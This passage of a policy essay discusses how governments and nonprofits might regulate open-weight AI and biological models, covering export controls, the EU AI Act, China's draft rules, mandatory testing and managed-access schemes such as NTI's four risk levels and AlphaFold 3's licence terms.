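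Chips are the most obvious physical chokepoint. Developers need thousands of advanced chips to train a leading language model, and only a few companies make the chips or the equipment used to produce them. An article in Just Security argues that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose costs and delays, though they can no longer determine which country leads in AI. Restricting chips slows every model a country might train, including harmless ones. It also does little to limit specialised biological tools, which often need only modest computing power.

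Unpublished weights are another possible chokepoint. While a developer holds the only copies, a state can require a licence to export them and punish anyone who steals them. After publication, the remaining chokepoint is the computing needed to run the model. Most people can use a model as large as Kimi K3 only through a hosting company, and a government could require that company to check its customers. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department clearer power over remote use of controlled technology.

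None of this would stop someone who runs a smaller model on a personal computer. A separate article in Just Security argues that partial limits on public information would fail to contain it. The article recommends instead that officials judge each model's risks and choose a suitable form of release. A government that wants to do this needs a law on publication, because export rules are designed to control who may send something abroad.

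### Europe's exemption for open-source models

The EU passed such a law in 2024. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Their providers must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give information to companies that build products on the model;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

A provider is exempt from the first two duties if it publishes the weights, with information about the model's design and use, under a free and open-source licence. It does not have to publish the training code, so a model can qualify without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines do not count a licence as open source if it imposes special terms on very large users. GLM-5.3's licence includes a security review for very large companies, so it probably would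 not qualify.

The exemption does not apply to a model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate smaller models. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, whether or not it plans to publish the weights. This distinction is sensible because a dangerous model should be tested even if it is open, though openness is a good reason to spare a harmless one some paperwork.

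Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would achieve little once weights are public, so the Act's value for open-weight models depends mostly on what developers do before publication.

### China's draft and the use of Chinese models

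China's policy matters because most of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim of the controls was to prevent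 misuse.

The exemption leaves GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro available, which makes sense because Beijing could not recover the copies. The simplified procedure may matter more for safety, because officials could use it to examine a new model before its developer published the weights and delay a dangerous release that no American agency could stop. But they could treat it as a formality, or use it to keep the best models for China's own government. The list was still a draft in early December. Until the final version takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

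American politicians have focused on who uses Chinese models. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees issued a report on the growing use of these models by American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash. The chairs called this use a security risk and warned that companies might need years to remove the models. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American alternatives (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026).

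These measures might protect a power company from a hidden fault in a foreign model, but they would not stop a criminal from downloading the same model and using it to attack the company. The chairs cannot make law on their own, and in early December their proposals were still recommendations.

| Measure | What it covers | Treatment of open-weight models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
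| US export rule, January 2025 | Closed weights above 10²⁶ operations | Excluded | Abandoned |
| US directive, June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None, since both were hosted | Lifted |
| US voluntary framework, August 2026 | Advanced models with strong cyber abilities | Reportedly excluded | In use but unpublished |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models | Fewer duties, unless the risk is systemic | In force |
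| China's export controls | 23 AI technologies | Exempt if already public | Draft |
| House chairs' proposals | Use of Chinese models in sensitive work | Barred from that work | Recommendation |

### Can we trust officials with the decision?

The argument for state control is that strangers bear most of the harm from a dangerous release, so someone should decide on their behalf. The state should have that role only if officials can recognise a dangerous model, will use their power for safety, and can enforce rules on the developers who matter.

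Tests by AISI and CAISI have shown that governments can recognise at least some dangers, but having good testers does not guarantee that ministers will consult them. By Anthropic's account, the Commerce Department imposed a restriction in June after a report of a technique that exposed nothing unusual. If this was a mistake, customers lost less than three weeks of access. Wrongly allowing publication would have been irreversible, so officials can reasonably act on weaker evidence when they can quickly reverse the restriction.

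Secrecy makes it hard to tell caution from favouritism. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, which led some people to suspect the government was targeting the company. The later request to OpenAI suggests a wider concern about hacking. But the government published no reasons when it issued the directive, so outsiders had little evidence to test either explanation.

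Supporters of state control can answer that this is an argument for better procedures. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The agency could publish its standards and decisions while showing the dangerous details only to a judge.

The US Constitution may require something similar, because courts are hostile to prior restraint, or forbidding a publication in advance. Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they still treat a ban on releasing open models as prior restraint and argue that any agency's authority must come from Congress. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. Such protections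 could follow *Freedman v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court's 1965 decision on film censorship, which required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to prevent a showing, and prove its case there.

States may also misuse this power. A government could call a model dangerous because it answers questions about a massacre that the ruling party denies. A legal definition of danger limited to mass casualties and attacks on vital systems would help in a country with independent courts but do little elsewhere. Governments could also exploit their early access to models. The NSA decides which models the American order covers and also spies on foreign networks, so a model that finds unknown flaws would be useful to it. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but having a civilian body with no spying duties run the tests would be a stronger protection.

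### Small developers and foreign ones

Large companies can spread the cost of testing over many customers, while a charity that gives away its model cannot. If a full review cost $2 million, OpenAI could easily pay for it, but a university laboratory might abandon the project. Lawmakers usually try to spare small developers by exempting models that took little computing power to train, an approach that works fairly well for language models but badly for biological models.

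The larger version of Evo 2, for example, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, using the common estimate of six operations per parameter per training token. That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about one forty-fifth of the threshold in the abandoned American rule. A threshold low enough to include Evo 2 would also include many harmless language models.

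A better law would regulate models by what they do. For example, it could require a review of any capable tool, whatever its size, that predicts how human viruses escape immunity. A public laboratory could run the tests free for developers with little money. *Beyond the Binary* similarly recommends different levels of release rather than a simple choice between open and closed.

Even a good national law may shift releases to other countries. The day after the June directive, Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that customers could run regardless of borders. The directive did not cause the launch, which Z.ai must have prepared earlier, but it gave customers a reason to prefer a model that Washington could not switch off. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get comparable abilities elsewhere.

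This objection is weaker when the controlled model is well ahead, because a national rule might give defenders a few extra months. Those months would help much less against a pathogen than against hackers, so other countries need to adopt the rules for biology too. China's draft is a modest reason for hope, since it shows that Beijing also sees some AI exports as a risk.

### Mandatory testing for open and closed models

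Dario Amodei proposed compulsory testing for all sufficiently capable models during the dispute of July 2026. The July letter's signatories objected to restrictions on open weights, but a commentator in Tech Policy Press argued that the campaign "overshot its mark". The commentator thought that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers, like those of closed models, should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

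A testing law could work as follows:

1. Every developer runs a short, inexpensive screen for a few grave dangers.
2. If the model exceeds a published limit, a public laboratory tests it in the form in which people will receive it. For a hosted model, this includes the host's safeguards. For published weights, testers first remove the refusals and try to restore any ability the developer excluded.
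3. The laboratory reports within a fixed period, such as 30 days.
4. The agency allows the release, requires changes or asks a court to block it.

The same model could pass as a hosted service and fail as a download. Both versions would face the same limit on remaining risk, though supporters of open weights may think the result unfair.

The hardest question is what should happen if the laboratory misses its deadline. If the developer may then publish, an overworked agency will let some dangerous models through. If the developer must keep waiting, the agency can suppress a harmless model by doing nothing. The law could let developers release a hosted model unless the agency objects, but require the agency's approval before they release dangerous weights. The stricter rule for weights would look more like prior restraint, so American courts would probably examine it closely.

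Dries Buytaert would allow a government to block a release only if product safeguards and rules about product use could not prevent a serious danger in time. His condition fits the final step of this system well. It would be too demanding for testing, because officials often cannot know how serious the danger is until someone has tested the model.

### Nonprofits and volunteers who publish models

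Most of these laws depend on what a developer does, not on whether it is a charity. The American exemption for published software applies equally to a company, a nonprofit and a student. In the EU, a charity that gives away a general-purpose model can be its provider, because the AI Act covers models supplied free of charge. But the Act applies to supply in the course of a commercial activity, so a volunteer who uploads a model as a hobby may fall outside it. Most people who fine-tune someone else's model don't count as providers, because under the Commission's guidelines they generally become providers only if they use more than a third of the computing that trained the original.

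Other laws protect small developers indirectly. California's 2025 law on advanced AI placed its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a level few nonprofits approach. From 9 December 2026, new EU liability rules treat software as a product whose maker may have to compensate people injured by a defect. The rules exclude free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds a volunteer's model into a medical device can therefore be liable for the device, but the volunteer is not.

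This leniency encourages people to share useful work, and it does no harm for almost all models. But it leaves a gap for the fifteen-person charity whose vaccine-design model turned out to be good at proposing mutations that evade vaccines. The charity could ignore the June order, which is voluntary and about hacking, and the export rules would probably exempt its published weights. The EU's duties for general-purpose models would most likely not cover such a specialised tool. American criminal law punishes people who knowingly help others make biological weapons, but the charity has no such intention.

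Unless a grant imposed its own conditions, the charity might therefore publish without telling any federal official. A state attorney general could intervene under charity law but would first have to hear about the model. A volunteer group with no legal organisation would lack even that oversight. A short duty to notify a public laboratory before publishing this kind of tool would fill much of the gap, provided it also applied to volunteers and the laboratory could ask a court for a delay.

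## Restricted access run by a nonprofit or a shared body

If a public laboratory warned the fifteen-person charity about its vaccine-design model, the charity could use managed access instead of publishing the weights or shelving the model. It would limit the model, or only its more dangerous functions, to people it has checked. Companies do this with their restricted tiers, but they also have commercial reasons to accept or refuse a customer. A nonprofit, or a body that several institutions run together, could choose users purely for the public benefit if it could pay for the work.

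### How managed access works

Suppose a virologist wants to use a model that predicts how viruses mutate. The organisation that runs it would take these steps:

1. **Sort the functions by danger.** Anyone may predict a protein's shape, but suggesting mutations that evade immunity requires approval.
2. **Check the applicant.** Staff confirm who she is, where she works and why she needs the restricted function.
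3. **Choose hosted or local use.** She can send requests to the organisation's computers or, if it trusts her with a copy, run the weights on her own.
4. **Keep records.** The organisation logs what she asks for and looks for requests that do not fit her project.
5. **Hear appeals.** If staff refuse her, someone else reconsiders the decision.
6. **Withdraw access after misuse.** Closing an account ends only hosted use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, for example, grant a revocable licence, but revoking it does not delete a local copy.

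Identity checks and records work best together. An identity check cannot detect gradual misuse, and monitoring cannot show who is responsible if users are anonymous. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), which adapts banks' checks against money laundering to biological AI, therefore recommends both, along with screening the sequences that the model generates.

### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's four levels

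The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, runs a project on AI and biology called the AIxBio Global Forum. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for NTI, sorts tools into four levels by how much they could help someone cause harm. A tool may belong at a higher level if it was trained on new laboratory data, produces designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms.

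| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of one gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Such users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
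| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | Such users with a specific project that requires it | Such users with a reason to need it |

To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a plausible link to a relevant institution or group. To accept a user's reason for access, staff would also speak to the user or check an official identity document, and look for evidence of scientific work. For a specific project, they would examine grant documents, ask about the institution's oversight or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

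The framework requires less checking for hosted use, which the operator can monitor, but it is still stricter than current practice. Evo 2, whose weights anyone can download, resembles the example for level 2, although it might merit a lower rating because viruses are missing from its training data.

The weakest part is letting approved users have full copies of level 3 and level 4 models. Carter and Butchello want a licence to forbid further sharing, but Meta's first LLaMA model leaked soon after approved researchers received it. Carter and Butchello also mention letting users work with the weights on protected computers that block downloads, which should be the normal arrangement for a level 4 model.

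The checks also favour people with respectable careers, some of whom could still do harm. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and such a person could pass every check in the framework. For dangerous orders, DNA suppliers often also ask for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello ask for less because a model supplies only a design, not physical material.

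NTI plans to define the risk levels more clearly and work with partners on a platform that demonstrates managed access.

### How academics get AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. Google DeepMind has let academics apply for its weights since November 2024. The application form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, sets these terms:

- The weights are free, but only for non-commercial work at universities and other non-commercial organisations.
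- Applicants give their name, country, work email address and a web page that confirms their organisation exists.
- Google has sole discretion over requests and aims to answer within two to three business days.
- Each file contains an identifier unique to the request, and users may share the weights only inside their organisation.
- Users may not train a similar model on AlphaFold 3's output.

Boston University tells its researchers to expect an answer within a few hours to a few days. According to Monash University's *AlphaFold 3* page, the university supplies the code and databases on its shared computers, but each user must obtain the weights personally. This is tedious, but it means a named person has accepted the terms for each copy.

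These terms mainly protect a business. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reports that the developers consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the added biosecurity risk. In ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, a DeepMind vice president refers instead to the ability "to pursue commercial drug discovery". The rules therefore exclude a vaccine company with excellent security while admitting a university laboratory with poor security. NTI's criteria, based on a user's identity and purpose, are better suited to a dangerous model.

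The identifier is worth copying because it could show whose file leaked. But it would help only after a leak, and only if the person responsible had not found and removed it.

A process with quick replies can still be unfair. Applicants need a Google account, which is awkward in China, where the government blocks most of Google's services. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Hosted access can help researchers at such newer and poorer institutions because they do not need expensive computers. Google DeepMind offers a hosted version of AlphaFold 3 for non-commercial use, though it handles fewer kinds of molecule.

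### When a model should become more open

*Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered system in which a model's openness depends on how well its developer has demonstrated its safety. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a leading model exceeded a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science, its developer could let credentialed researchers download the weights and let other researchers use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that does not give them the weights. A developer that could not release the model safely would withhold it.

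Before moving a model to a more open tier, the developer would need credible evidence that it could control the risks. It could present a safety case, which uses evidence and argument to support a precise claim, such as "no modified version of this model helps a beginner make a pathogen". Better ways to trace copies might eventually justify more openness too. The proposal sets no numerical thresholds and leaves government testing institutes and specialists to develop them.

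This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is reasonable for an irreversible step. To avoid blocking every powerful model, the rule should name the tests and the passing results in advance. Developers should also try the sandbox before allowing downloads, since each download creates another copy that could leak.

### The breach at UK Biobank

*Beyond the Binary* cites UK Biobank, a British charity, as a model for giving access only to trusted users. UK Biobank holds genetic and medical data on 500,000 volunteers and lets approved researchers study it with names and addresses removed. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned the charity that someone was offering the data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace.

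UK Biobank (2026) found three such listings and traced them to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, someone who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's account. The charity restricted downloads of volunteers' records but let researchers download their results, and nobody checked whether the results files contained records. The charity believes nobody bought the data, but it relied heavily on what the hospitals told it.

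UK Biobank banned the institutions involved. At the British government's request, it also closed its platform to every researcher until it could check files before those files left the platform. The Next Web reports that an investigation in March had already found that the data had leaked dozens of times through the code-sharing site GitHub.

A hosted model is easier to protect because its users need only its answers, not its weights. But someone can borrow a colleague's account just as easily, and closing a model after a breach would interrupt vaccine research. Until 2024, UK Biobank let researchers keep most kinds of data on their own computers if they promised to delete them after the project. The charity must now ask for proof of deletion and audit the responses. An organisation that gave out weights would have the same problem, with files that could be much more dangerous.

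### A shared custodian

Many small developers could not afford to run managed access well. Smaller organisations told Carter and Butchello about the cost of hosting, lawyers and staff to check users. American national laboratories already had these resources. One option in the report is an independent platform that would host tools from many developers and apply consistent rules.

Carter and Butchello want research funders to pay for new platforms where necessary and to offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly. NTI's *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* says government funders should contribute and names the US National Science Foundation and National Institutes of Health. This seems fair because the public gets most of the benefit and users in poorer countries could not pay high fees.

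The platform's operator would be responsible for governance, but the report does not say who should sit on its board. A US government laboratory could run the computers, though some foreign scientists might not trust it. Others might fear that revealing their research interests would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. An international nonprofit would probably win their trust more easily, especially if its board included scientists from several countries, public health officials and security specialists. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has already committed to a broad access platform for its own tools.

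Shared custody could also reduce the unilateralist's curse among members, because no single member would have the weights to publish, but it would not restrain developers who never joined.

The report leaves open who would be responsible for mistakes, though some of the organisations interviewed worried about legal liability. If the custodian approved someone who then used a model to design a pathogen, the developer could say it had handed over the decision, and a new nonprofit might have no money to compensate the victims. The custody agreement should therefore state who is liable, and funders should pay for insurance and an outside auditor. Insurance could not cover the full cost of a pandemic, but an insurer would have a reason to inspect the custodian's security.

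### Ten universities with a vaccine model

Suppose ten universities have built a model that designs surface proteins for respiratory viruses. It can make the proteins more stable, which is useful in vaccines, but it can also suggest changes that would help a virus evade immunity. The universities trained it partly on new measurements from their own laboratories, so it belongs at NTI's highest level.

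Other scientists need to check the work, but code and training data together would let a skilled team with enough computing rebuild the model. The consortium could divide access as follows:

| Part | Access |
|---|---|
| Scientific paper, code and results for harmless viruses | Everyone |
| Predictions of protein stability | Hosted, for identified users with a reason |
| Predictions of immune evasion | Hosted, for approved projects, with every answer screened |
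| Weights and new laboratory measurements | Nobody outside the custodian's technical staff |

Most scientific journals and many funders require researchers to share data and tools. The consortium should therefore negotiate an exception before it submits the paper and give the journal's reviewers hosted access to the full model.

A paid officer would confirm each applicant's identity. For the immune-evasion function, a virologist and a biosecurity specialist from outside the applicant's university would then judge the project. If they disagreed, a third reviewer would join them. The model's developers could advise but not vote, because some applicants would be their scientific rivals. If 200 people applied each year and each application took five hours to review, the reviews would take 1,000 hours a year, a little over half of one full-time job. Computing and monitoring would cost extra.

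### An insider, a rival and a refused applicant

The first risk is an engineer who wants to leak the weights. If each university kept a copy, and each copy had an independent 2% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% in one year and 64% in five, compared with 2% and about 10% for a single copy. The custodian should therefore hold the only working copy and require two people to approve any transfer. Each user should also have a personal security key, to make accounts harder to borrow. If the weights leaked anyway, the consortium could quickly warn health agencies and DNA suppliers.

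A rival's open release would weaken the case for restricting access to a model, even if no one broke the access rules. In March 2026 the nonprofit OpenFold Consortium published the weights, code and training data of OpenFold3, an open counterpart to AlphaFold 3. The release came about 16 months after academics could first apply for AlphaFold 3's weights. The consortium reported competitive results in most of the areas it tested. OpenFold3 may still not match AlphaFold 3 exactly. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* noted differences in an earlier version.

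If someone published a rival to the vaccine model, the universities should test it before relaxing any rules. If it matched their model on stability but not on immune evasion, they could open only the stability function to everyone. If it matched on both, they could stop requiring an approved project for hosted use, because refusing vaccine researchers would achieve little. They should still keep the weights and measurements private if releasing them would help someone improve the rival model or apply it to other viruses.

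Suppose a virologist at a new laboratory in Ghana applies during an outbreak. An automated check rejects her because she has a personal email address and no publications. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees recommended using human judgement for this reason. The officer could call her and accept a letter from the health ministry instead. If the reviewers still refused, she should receive written reasons and be able to appeal to people not involved in the decision, with an answer within 24 hours during an outbreak.

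While she waited, the custodian's staff could run the model for her and send her any results they judged safe to share. A US national laboratory already does something similar with a sensitive model of how epidemics spread. It runs scenarios for government agencies and explains the results, although limited computing power restricts how often it can.

The consortium should also publish its refusals and successful appeals by country. If it refused a third of applicants from Africa but only a twentieth of those from Europe, it would have to explain the difference or change its criteria.
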